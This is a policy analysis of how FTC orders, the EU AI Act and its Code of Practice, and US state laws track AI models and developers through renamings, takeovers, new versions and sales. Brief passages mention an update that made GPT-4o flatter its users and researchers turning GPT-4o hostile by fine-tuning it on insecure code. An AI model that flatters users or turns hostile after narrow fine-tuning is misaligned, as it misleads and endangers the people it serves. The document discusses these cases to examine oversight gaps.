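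Outsiders have weaker methods. For example, former users could supply 1,000 photos they had uploaded to Ever, and a tester could check whether a Paravision model recognised those people more reliably than 1,000 similar people who had never used the app. A clear difference would be suspicious, but finding none would prove little, because any single image may affect a model only slightly. Comparing the new weights with the old ones would give better evidence, but the order required Paravision to destroy the old ones. The FTC could have asked the company to keep a sealed copy, since the order allows it to retain material at a government agency's request.

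### Twitter's order under new owners

Twitter first came under an FTC order in 2011, after hackers had gained access to private tweets and the ability to send false ones from any account, including Barack Obama's. According to BCSA (2026), a California state agency, Twitter paid no penalty at the time but accepted that it would face penalties if it misrepresented its privacy and security practices. From 2013 to 2019 it targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for account security. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million and accepted a stricter order, whose obligations run until 2042 according to the EFF, a digital rights group.

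The 2022 order, which is attached to X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), requires the company to:

- tell the truth about how it collects, uses and protects personal information
- run a privacy and security programme, and assess the risks of any new or modified product that uses such information before introducing it
- write a detailed privacy review if the product poses a material risk
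- hire an independent assessor, whom the FTC must approve, for the first year and then for every two-year period
- report mergers, sales and similar changes within 14 days

The order defines the respondent as Twitter, Inc. and its successors and assigns, so each change of owner left one identifiable company responsible.

| Date | Change | Company bound by the order |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | the FTC issues the order | Twitter, Inc. |
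| October 2022 | Elon Musk buys Twitter | Twitter, Inc. |
| March 2023 | Twitter, Inc. merges into X Corp. | **X Corp.** |
| July 2023 | the Twitter service becomes X | X Corp. |
| March 2025 | X Corp. and xAI come under one parent | X Corp. |
| February 2026 | SpaceX acquires that parent | X Corp. |

The order's privacy programme and assessment requirements also cover most businesses that X Corp. controls. The order has no similar clause for companies that control X Corp., so SpaceX's ownership of X Corp. does not by itself make SpaceX, or the sister company that runs Grok, a respondent. However, if SpaceX moved X's users and their data to another subsidiary, that subsidiary would probably be bound as a successor or assign.

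### Posts that train Grok

Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reports that Grok trains on American users' posts by default. The FTC order has little effect on this training because its definition of protected information excludes anything a user "intends to make public". A holiday photo counts as protected information in a direct message but not in a public post.

The order would require X Corp. to assess the risks before giving direct messages to Grok's developer for training, but it would not forbid the training outright. If X Corp. found a material risk, its written review would have to cover the notice and consent it planned, the recipients of the data and the safeguards. Outsiders would struggle to find out about such a review, because the order does not require X Corp. to publish it. X Corp. must give the FTC its later outside assessments only on request,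 and parts of the latest one are blacked out in the public version of its petition.

### Clauses that voluntary commitments lack

The White House commitments of July 2023 have almost none of the clauses that make these orders traceable.

| | Everalbum order | Twitter order | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers successors | yes | yes | no provision |
| Notice of a merger or sale | within 14 days | within 14 days | no provision |
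| Copy of the terms for a new entity | for 10 years | for 5 years | no provision |
| Sworn report listing all business names | after one year | after 240 days | no provision |
| Outside check on compliance | none | first year, then every two years | no provision |

The orders also have docket numbers, which stay the same when a company is renamed. The FTC's 2011 order against Twitter, its 2022 order and X Corp.'s 2026 petition are all in Docket C-4316, so a reader can use that number to find them without knowing what the company was called at the time.

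A company could easily copy most of these clauses into its safety framework. It could promise to bind any successor, announce a sale within 14 days and keep a public list of its former names. A buyer could still abandon these promises, but outsiders would at least know which company to ask about them.

### What an order cannot do

The FTC can impose such an order only if it can prove that a company broke the law or if the company agrees to settle. The possibility that a product is dangerous is not enough. Everalbum did not have to delete its models until more than three years after it first used customers' photos for training. Both orders concern privacy, so neither requires anyone to test whether Grok helps with weapons or whether a new version matches its published evaluations. If an AI company published false safety results, the FTC could seek an order about those claims with the same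 clauses on successors and notice.

Outside assessments can miss a breach. The 2011 order required an assessment every two years, but Twitter misused phone numbers and email addresses for about six years before the company itself disclosed the problem. The 2022 order has stricter rules for assessors, who may not rely primarily on what management tells them.

An order's effect also depends on whether the agency is willing to enforce it. In July 2023, X Corp. asked a federal court to end or change the 2022 order. It complained that the FTC had demanded information about journalists and had pressed the company's assessor, Ernst & Young, to find faults. An Ernst & Young partner had testified to feeling that the FTC was trying to influence the outcome of the assessment before it began. The FTC opposed the request, as Law360 reported in *FTC Fights X Corp.'s 'Drastic' Bid To End Privacy Settlement*,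 and a magistrate judge denied it that November.

On 15 May 2026 X Corp. petitioned the FTC to end the order. It argued that the order was imposed on "a company that no longer exists", because Twitter, Inc. had merged into X Corp. and the people responsible for the failures had left. X Corp. does not deny that the order binds it. It filed as the respondent and emphasised that it had paid the penalty and completed two outside assessments. It also cited a 1995 decision to set aside old orders for DC Comics, the successor to National Comics. That decision shows that the FTC can release a successor from an order, but also that the order binds the successor until the FTC does so.

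In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), three senators object that X Corp.'s reasoning would let any company escape an order by changing its name or merging. The objection is persuasive, because a successors clause would have little effect if a merger were enough to end the order. Better conduct over many years, however, could be a good reason to end an order early.

A stronger argument for X Corp. is that a California appeal court ruled that Twitter's privacy policy had disclosed the advertising use. But that ruling came in a private lawsuit under state law, and Twitter had waived its right to contest the order's validity when it accepted the order in a settlement. The argument about AI is weaker. X Corp. claims that compliance diverts engineers from AI work, but it also promises to keep its privacy programmes if the order ends, so it would save mainly on reports and assessments.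 X Corp. puts the total cost of the order at nearly $17 million over four years, a small sum for a company at the centre of Musk's AI business.

MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026) reports that 12 states led by Iowa support the petition. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, opposes it together with 14 other organisations, and BCSA warns that granting it could look like a political pardon. Villafranco (2026), in *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, objects more broadly to the FTC's habit of imposing 20-year orders. Twenty years is a long time in this industry, but a shorter term would make it easier for a company to wait out an order.

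The FTC has recently been willing to withdraw orders. It set aside one against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying the order "unduly burdens innovation", and the Trump administration told the agency in its AI Action Plan to look for others. The FTC also has less protection from political pressure since the Supreme Court ended its independence from the president in June 2026, as Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* reports.

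The FTC (2026) invited comments on X Corp.'s petition until 2 July, after which it would vote. It does not appear to have announced a decision. If it rejects the main request, it could still grant X Corp.'s alternative and end the order by 31 December 2026. That would be more than 15 years early and before the company has to prepare for its next outside assessment.

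## The EU AI Act: one model through many versions

Unlike an FTC order, which binds only a company the agency has brought a case against and that company's successors, the European Union's AI Act binds every provider of a *general-purpose AI model*. Such a model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

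The provider of any such model must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training effort, or "compute".

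These duties apply to each model, so a company that releases an update needs to know whether it has made a new model or a new version of an existing one.

### Where a model begins

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives it its general abilities. Any later work on the model by the same provider, or on that provider's behalf, counts as part of the same model, even after release (paragraph 22, or 23 in some copies).

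The product's name doesn't affect whether a model counts as new. If the invented company Alder renames its model Finch as Wren, Wren is the same model because it comes from the same pre-training run. If Alder trains a replacement from scratch and calls it Finch, the replacement is a new model, and Alder must prepare a full set of documents for it.

The Commission chose a broad definition because developers work in overlapping steps that leave no clear boundary between models. Developers merge weights, compress them, or use a large model to train a smaller one (distillation).

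Distillation is also the hardest case for the rule. Suppose Alder trains Finch with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses 5 × 10²⁴ to distil it into Finch Mini. The systemic-risk duties cover Finch Mini if it is a version of Finch. As a separate model, it would fall below the 10²⁵ threshold, because the guidelines don't require Alder to count the compute that trained the parent. The lifecycle paragraph mentions distillation, which favours treating Finch Mini as a version of Finch. But a small model trained from scratch on Finch's output arguably has its own pre-training run, which would make it a separate model.

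The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In the meantime, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### The same modification by two companies

Under a different rule, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version explicitly limits this threshold to modifications by anyone other than the original provider.

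If a company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, it uses a substitute threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models. The Commission generally considers a model that generates language or images to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP.

In the table, Alder and another invented company, Birch, each make the same three modifications to Finch. One unit is 10²⁴ FLOP. Finch took 60 units to train, so the normal threshold is 20 units. The substitute threshold is about 3.3 units.

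| Compute used for the modification | Alder makes it | Birch makes it and knows Finch's figure | Birch makes it and cannot estimate the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | same model | Birch is not a provider | Birch is not a provider |
| 10 units | same model | Birch is not a provider | **Birch is a provider** |
| 24 units | same model | **Birch is a provider** | **Birch is a provider** |

After the 24-unit modification, Alder has to update Finch's documents and reassess its risks, but only Birch has to notify the Commission of a new model. Birch's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification and the data used for it. But because Finch has systemic risk, Birch also takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

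It makes sense to treat the companies differently because Alder already has continuing duties for Finch, while Birch would otherwise have none. The Commission also considers that Alder could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification by someone else would change the risks.

The 10-unit row shows that Birch may acquire duties only because Alder keeps its training figure secret. Even a known figure may be imprecise, since the Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. Finch's true figure could be between 42 and 78 units, which puts the threshold anywhere from 14 to 26, so even the 24-unit modification may not exceed it.

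The 2-unit row is more worrying for safety. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes institutions that materially changed a model's capabilities with a fairly small dataset and far less than a third of the original compute. The researchers who made GPT-4o hostile by fine-tuning it on insecure code also needed only thousands of examples. If Birch made a similar change to Finch, it would stay far below the threshold, and Alder would not have made the change. The Act might then hold no company responsible for the altered model.

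The Commission could still treat Birch as a provider, because the threshold is only an indicator and the legal test is whether the change is significant. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the threshold almost as a fixed rule, saying that outsiders become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few current modifications do.

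It can also be unclear who made a modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the Commission may consider who controls the weights. Businesses that fine-tuned GPT-4o never held its weights, so there is a good argument that their versions remained part of OpenAI's model.

### Grok 4.6 and the GPT series

Grok 4.6 is an example of the lifecycle rule in use. Its training summary is the second version of SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which lists the model as "Grok 4.6 (fine-tuning of Grok 4.5)". The company says it trained Grok 4.5 further on data that included anonymised records of work in Cursor, the coding tool.

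The guidelines call for this, since the same provider developed Grok 4.6 from the same pre-training run. But anyone who searches for a summary under "Grok 4.6" may miss a document named after its predecessor.

The company's date for placing Grok 4.6 on the EU market, 12 August 2026, fits the rule less well. The Act defines that date as the first time a model becomes available there, so a version of Grok 4.5 should have Grok 4.5's date. The difference matters little here because Grok 4.5 came out only five weeks earlier. It could matter more for an older model, because the date determines how long the provider must keep documents and whether it gets extra time to comply.

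The summary also names the provider as SpacexAI LLC, with a footnote reading "Formerly known as xAI LLC". This is good evidence that the July change gave the same legal entity a new name. It doesn't establish what happened in October, when SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC appeared in Grok's terms of service.

OpenAI declares the opposite for several of its models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) each state that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model".

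| Model | Declared relation to earlier models | Placed on the EU market | Date of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | new model | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | new model | 23 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | fine-tuning of Grok 4.5 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 |

Version numbers don't reliably show whether two releases are legally the same model. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are separate models and that it has separate duties for each, although their names suggest two versions of one model.

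OpenAI adds that each summary also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 summaries don't list those releases, so a customer can't use them to tell which later models are covered. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) contains the same declaration. A list of covered versions, updated with each release, would solve the problem with little effort.

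Outsiders also have to rely on each company's account of how its models are related. A provider knows whether it did a new pre-training run, but customers can see only the name, the price and the answers. The Commission can demand the technical records, so it is much better placed to check.

### What a Model Report must say about versions

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has more detailed rules on updates to models with systemic risk. It defines a model as something that may exist in many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. By that definition, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards, are two versions of one model.

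Companies that sign the safety chapter, as xAI did, promise to send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time a model reaches the market. The office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. A full report must include:

- every version on the market, in use or about to be released, and how the versions differ in safeguards and systemic risks
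- the system prompt and the principles the model should follow
- the test results, with comparisons across versions and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the reasons why the company considers the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months

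The fourth item is especially useful for tracking a model through updates, because the company must state in advance what would invalidate its safety argument. If one of those conditions occurs, the company has grounds to update the report.

| What happens | When the company must update the report |
|---|---|
| It deliberately changes the model in a way that materially undermines the safety argument | before it releases the change |
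| A serious incident, a new use or a better test materially undermines the argument | within a reasonable time |
| Six months pass, and the model is among the company's most capable | by the end of the six months, with exceptions |

Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed, and must reach the AI Office within five business days of the company approving it. Before releasing a deliberate change of the kind in the first row, the company must also repeat the full risk assessment, though it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. This is stricter than what OpenAI did with GPT-5, when it published test results weeks after changing the model.

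The six-month rule has three exceptions. A company can skip the update if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The rule also stops applying to a model once newer ones overtake it, even if many customers still use it. After that, the company must update the report only when something undermines its safety argument.

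Whether the code requires new tests also depends on whether a change affects *systemic* risk. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users came before the code, but it is a useful example. OpenAI's framework would not have required new tests for it. The code gives a stronger basis for requiring them because it lists public mental health among the risks that companies should consider. But the company makes the first judgement, and it could still conclude that flattery doesn't undermine its safety argument.

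### Relying on an earlier model's tests

The "similarly safe or safer" exception lets a company rely on an earlier assessment instead of repeating all of it. The company compares the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. An earlier model can serve as the reference if the company has completed a full assessment of it, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its report. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

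The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in design, abilities or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially.

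Independent outside evaluators don't have to test a model for a risk on which it qualifies. If it qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. The company doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that qualifies, either. This exemption is hard to justify, because customers need to know which older model's results the company is relying on. Google's model cards at least name the earlier card.

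Google's results show how the benchmark condition might work. The May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one more cybersecurity challenge than the March version, which seems negligible. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain in machine learning research would be much harder to call negligible.

Models released before the code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as references, even if nobody assessed them under its rules. This loophole is limited, since a new model that relies on one of them can be only slightly more capable than a model from mid-2025. But a company can still build on an assessment that was never thorough.

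The code appears to prevent the gradual drift that could occur if each model were compared only with the one before. Apart from those older models, a reference model must have had a full assessment of its own, so a company can't use one lightly tested model to justify testing the next one lightly. If a reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows it is dangerous, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

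### Documents and weights after release

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* requires signatories to update their documentation for new versions of a model and to keep both current and earlier editions for ten years after placing the model on the market. An investigator could therefore ask what a company recorded about a version it replaced years ago.

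The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal. The final rule counts them from its release, so late versions get the least protection. Suppose Alder releases Finch in August 2026, updates it heavily in 2029 and withdraws it in 2030. Alder may discard all its Finch documents in August 2036, seven years after that update, whereas the draft would have made it keep them until 2040. Most current models leave service within about two years, so the change makes less difference for them. Records of serious incidents have a separate minimum of five years, counted from the incident or the record, whichever is later.

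The ten-year rule covers documents but not model weights, so an investigator in 2035 could read how a company tested a model yet might be unable to repeat the tests.

If a company does keep the weights, the code requires it to keep protecting them after retirement until it securely deletes them or makes them public. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models does not mention security, so the code fills that gap. The requirement doesn't apply to any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so many retired models will probably lose this protection while their weights are still in storage.

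### Models from before August 2025

Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. The Commission applies this transition to a model's whole lifecycle, so later versions get the same deadline. If Alder released Finch in June 2025 and a much stronger version in October 2026, it would have until August 2027 to comply for both. A rival that released a new model in October 2026 would have to comply immediately.

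This gives companies some reason to keep updating an old model instead of training a new one. The incentive is probably weak at the frontier, where companies need new pre-training runs to compete.

Some older models may never have to comply because their providers will have withdrawn them before the deadline. OpenAI released GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 before August 2025 and plans to remove both from its API in January 2027, almost seven months before the deadline. If no other service in the EU still offers them by then, OpenAI will never have to produce the documents the Act requires for two of its most widely used models.

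The Commission doesn't expect providers to retrain older models, or make them unlearn material, if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify any such cases in the copyright policy and the training summary.

A third party that significantly changes an older model after 2 August 2025 probably can't rely on the transition period. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules seem to apply to that party, though only for the modified model. The law firm expects questions about how this will work in practice.

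### Putting a new name on a high-risk system

The Act has separate rules for AI *systems*, the finished applications that companies build around models. It classifies some as high-risk because of their use, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 25, a distributor, customer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
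- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A *substantial modification* here is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose.

If Alder sells a recruitment tool and Birch puts the Wren brand on it, Birch becomes the provider even if it doesn't change the code. The companies can divide the compliance work differently by contract. Alder is no longer the provider of that system, but it normally has to give Birch the information and technical access needed to comply.

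The guidelines on models have no equivalent to the first of these situations. Their examples cover a company that has a model developed for it, but not one that buys a finished model and sells it unchanged under a new brand. If Birch bought Finch's weights and trademark from Alder, it would clearly control the model but would have neither developed nor commissioned it. The Commission should add this case to the guidelines, because AI companies buy one another's assets fairly often.

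Article 25 will have little practical effect for some time. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed most duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Systems already in service on those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Rebranding does not change a system's design, so a company that relabels an old recruitment tool may become its provider and still have no high-risk duties.

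Mayer Brown's account of the Omnibus describes no change to the lifecycle rule or the one-third threshold. It gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines on models, but the 10²³ threshold it describes matches the one in the July 2025 text.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, test models itself, require a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before August it depended more on companies' goodwill. In May 2026, Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not yet agreed to give the Commission similar access to its Mythos system.

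Companies were slow to publish training summaries while the Commission could not yet fine them. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summaries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or the Mistral 3 models. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated more than seven months after the model's release and three days before enforcement began. Its summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated the day before that model's release.

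AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries five days into enforcement and estimated that another 20 models should have had one. Any such count depends on the lifecycle rule, because a release without its own summary may be a version of a model that already has one.

### Large changes to an old model, and changes around it

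The lifecycle rule works well against renaming, but it can keep very different versions under one legal identity. Developers now do a lot of training after pre-training. If Alder used 60 units of compute on pre-training and another 90 on later training, the result would still legally be Finch, even if it could do things the original could not. If Finch posed systemic risk, Alder would have to keep assessing its risks, which limits the danger. For less capable models, the Act requires up-to-date documents but no comparable safety assessment, however much the model changes.

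The code's safety chapter is less clear about changes to filters and routing, because it applies to models and not to the systems around them. Companies must still consider those systems when they assess a model's risks, and a change in safeguards can require a new Model Report.

For example, Claude Fable 5 has filters that pass dangerous requests to Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic loosened the filters so that Fable answered more questions about biological weapons, the change could undermine the safety argument, in which case Anthropic would have to update the report before release. If it tightened the filters so that Opus 4.8 also answered many harmless questions, the systemic risk would probably fall and no update would be due. But customers would get more of their answers from a different model, with different error rates. Some researchers therefore propose that a measured change in a service's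 behaviour should trigger new tests, whichever component caused it.

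## US state laws and China's register: reporting a new version, a new owner or a closure

Three American states and China also regulate the most capable models, but their rules on versions are far shorter than the EU's. Most of their duties begin with a listed event, such as the release of a new version or the end of a service, so other changes can go unreported. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. China has required companies to register certain algorithms since 2022 and later extended the system to generative AI.

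California and New York share their main definitions, and Illinois largely follows them. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained or started training such a model. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

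### California: a report for each substantial change

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A model counts as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. Before the law existed, Google opened an "experimental" frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to everyone with a free account. A company that did the same under SB 53 would struggle to fit that exception.

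Every report must include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information is enough. But the report does not have to give a snapshot identifier, name the model's predecessor or list the products that run on it. A developer could therefore comply with a report that identifies the model only by brand name and release date, and a reader could not tell which weights the developer had tested.

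SB 53 does not define "substantially modified" but requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides that a change is big enough to report. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one may never have to file a report, even if many small changes add up, as they could in Google's model cards.

A large developer writes its own test of what counts as a substantial change into its framework. It must comply with that framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial changes, but they don't need a framework, so they have no written test of what counts. They also aren't covered by the penalty clause.

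Most companies will probably tie their tests to catastrophic risk, the subject of the frameworks. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Under such tests, an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users probably wouldn't need a report.

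Several small training runs can bring a model under the law, because the law counts their total compute. If Alder trained Finch with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later fine-tuned it with another 3 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would make the new version a frontier model even though the first was not.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders would otherwise have to compare the two versions and guess at the reasons. xAI cited SB 53 in its December 2025 framework, then removed both numerical thresholds in June 2026, so it would have had to publish its justification by about the end of July.

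However, the law sets no standard for a good justification and does not stop a developer from weakening its framework. It also does not require advance notice, so a customer may learn of the change a month after it takes effect.

### Buying the developer or buying the model

SB 53 defines a developer's affiliates as anyone who controls it, anyone it controls, and anyone under the same controlling owner. This prevents a rich company from avoiding the stricter duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. A takeover can therefore also change a developer's duties, even if its models stay the same.

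Suppose Alder has revenue of $50 million a year and Birch, with $600 million, buys all its shares. Alder becomes a large developer and must publish a framework, although the text leaves some doubt about whether Birch's revenue from the year before the purchase counts immediately. If Birch later sells Alder to owners with little revenue, Alder can stop being a large developer and no longer have to publish a framework, even though the same model is still in service.

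The affiliate rule combines affiliates' revenue but does not make them responsible for each other's obligations. Alder must still file the reports, and Birch does not have to file them just because it owns Alder. The same applies to SpaceX, which owns the company that runs Grok, unless SpaceX also trains frontier models itself.

SB 53 is harder to apply when only the model is sold, because the law defines a developer as whoever did the training. If Alder sells Finch's weights to a retailer that has never trained a frontier model, the retailer could release a heavily modified Finch without a transparency report, provided its own training stayed well below 10²⁶ operations. Alder would not have to publish one either, because it would not be deploying the new version.

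A buyer that has already trained a frontier model of its own is a frontier developer, so it must report any new or substantially modified frontier model it deploys, apparently no matter who trained the original. The same sale could therefore require a report from one buyer but not from another.

Neither a renaming nor a closure triggers any duty under SB 53, but some duties may continue after a model is retired. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's storage of a model. If the theft of a model's weights leads to death or injury, the developer must report the incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. The rule on security practices is less helpful for old models because it covers "unreleased" weights, the same unclear word used in the White House commitments.

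### New York removes its rule for buyers

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally ensured that a frontier model always had a responsible developer, even after a sale. A company that acquired the full intellectual property rights in a model became the responsible developer, as long as the seller kept none of them. If the seller kept some rights, as a company that only licenses its model does, the seller remained responsible.

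The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removed the clause when it repealed the original article and replaced it with one much closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new article defines a developer by who trains the model, as SB 53 does, so New York now has the same gap. It also drops several other rules that would have helped outsiders track a model.

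| Subject | 2025 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer of all rights in a model | becomes the responsible developer | no rule |
| Small model distilled from a frontier model | covered if the compute cost more than $5 million | no separate rule |
| Records of safety tests | detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | no rule |
| How long the developer keeps records | while the model is deployed, plus five years | five years, for redacted information only |
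| Release despite an unreasonable risk of critical harm | forbidden | no such ban |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |

The change to record-keeping is probably the most damaging for investigators. Suppose Alder releases Finch in February 2027 and withdraws it in February 2030. The 2025 version would have required Alder to keep its test results until February 2035, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests.

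Under the final version, Alder must keep only the information it redacts from a published document, and must keep it for five years. The Act does not specify when the five years begin. If they begin on publication, the duty for Finch's first report ends in February 2032, two years after the model's withdrawal, and the duty for a model that stays in service for six years would end while the model is still in use. A developer that publishes its report without redactions has nothing to keep under this rule, even if its full test records are far more detailed than the published summary. SB 53 has the same five-year rule.

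New York's rule for new versions copies California's almost word for word. A report must accompany a new or substantially modified frontier model, and, as in California, the large developer decides what "substantially modified" means. A company can probably use the same report in both states.

### What New York's register records

New York does go further than California in one respect: it requires large developers to register. From January, none of them may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The state's Department of Financial Services opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports, and developers have until 1 January to register. The Act requires the statement to give:

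- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- its main address and its offices in New York
- anyone who owns at least 5% of a privately held developer, and anyone who did in the previous five years
- for a publicly traded company, only those who own at least 50%
- three people whom officials can contact

A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the frontier model changes owner or the information in the statement changes materially. If the register had existed at the start of 2026, xAI would have had to renew its statement after SpaceX's takeover, and probably again after each of that year's two renamings. A late filing costs $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size, though the attorney general may also be able to seek larger penalties.

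Companies on the register have to disclose former owners but not former names. Once a company stops using its old name, its renewed statement can leave that name out, and a reader would need the earlier statement to connect the two. The state must publish a list of registered developers, but the Act doesn't specify how much of each statement the list should contain or whether old entries must stay online.

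A new product name will probably not need reporting. "ChatGPT" is the name of a service OpenAI sells, and OpenAI does not obviously do business under that name as a company. The case would be different for a company like Everalbum, which traded under the name of its app, Ever.

The register also lists companies rather than models. Selling a frontier model is a reason to renew the statement, but the Act does not require the statement to list the models a developer owns. Alder could therefore sell Finch and file a new statement identical to the old one. The buyer would have to register only if it were a large frontier developer.

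The department could fix this without a new law, because it decides the form of the statement, can ask for further information in it, and can make rules on additional reporting. A list of each developer's frontier models, with their snapshot identifiers, product names, current owners and retirement dates, would take little effort to maintain and would let outsiders follow a model through these changes.

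### Illinois: an audit of a year with several models

Illinois's SB 315, the AI Safety Measures Act, will require large developers to undergo an outside audit every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must be independent and have technical expertise in AI safety. A takeover that pushes a small developer over the revenue threshold could therefore start the 90-day period.

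Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden says it covers compliance with the Act's obligations and an assessment of the company's internal controls, while DLA Piper (2026) says it covers compliance with the section on safety frameworks. This difference could determine whether an auditor has to check that the company published a report for every new version. On either reading, the auditor should examine the company's test for substantial modifications if that test is part of the framework, as it is in California and New York.

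A large developer may replace its models several times between audits. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks, so an auditor who looked only at the models in service on one day in December could miss it. An annual compliance audit makes sense only if it covers the whole year, including decisions about models that have since been withdrawn. Otherwise, a developer could keep an embarrassing release out of the audit by retiring it early.

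Suppose Alder offers Finch 5 until April 2028 and Finch 6 afterwards, changes its framework in July, and renames Finch 6 as Wren in October. The auditor should check the release of both models against the old framework, and Alder's handling of Finch 6 from July onwards against the new one. The auditor also needs to know that Wren is Finch 6 under a new name, or the report may appear to have left out a model.

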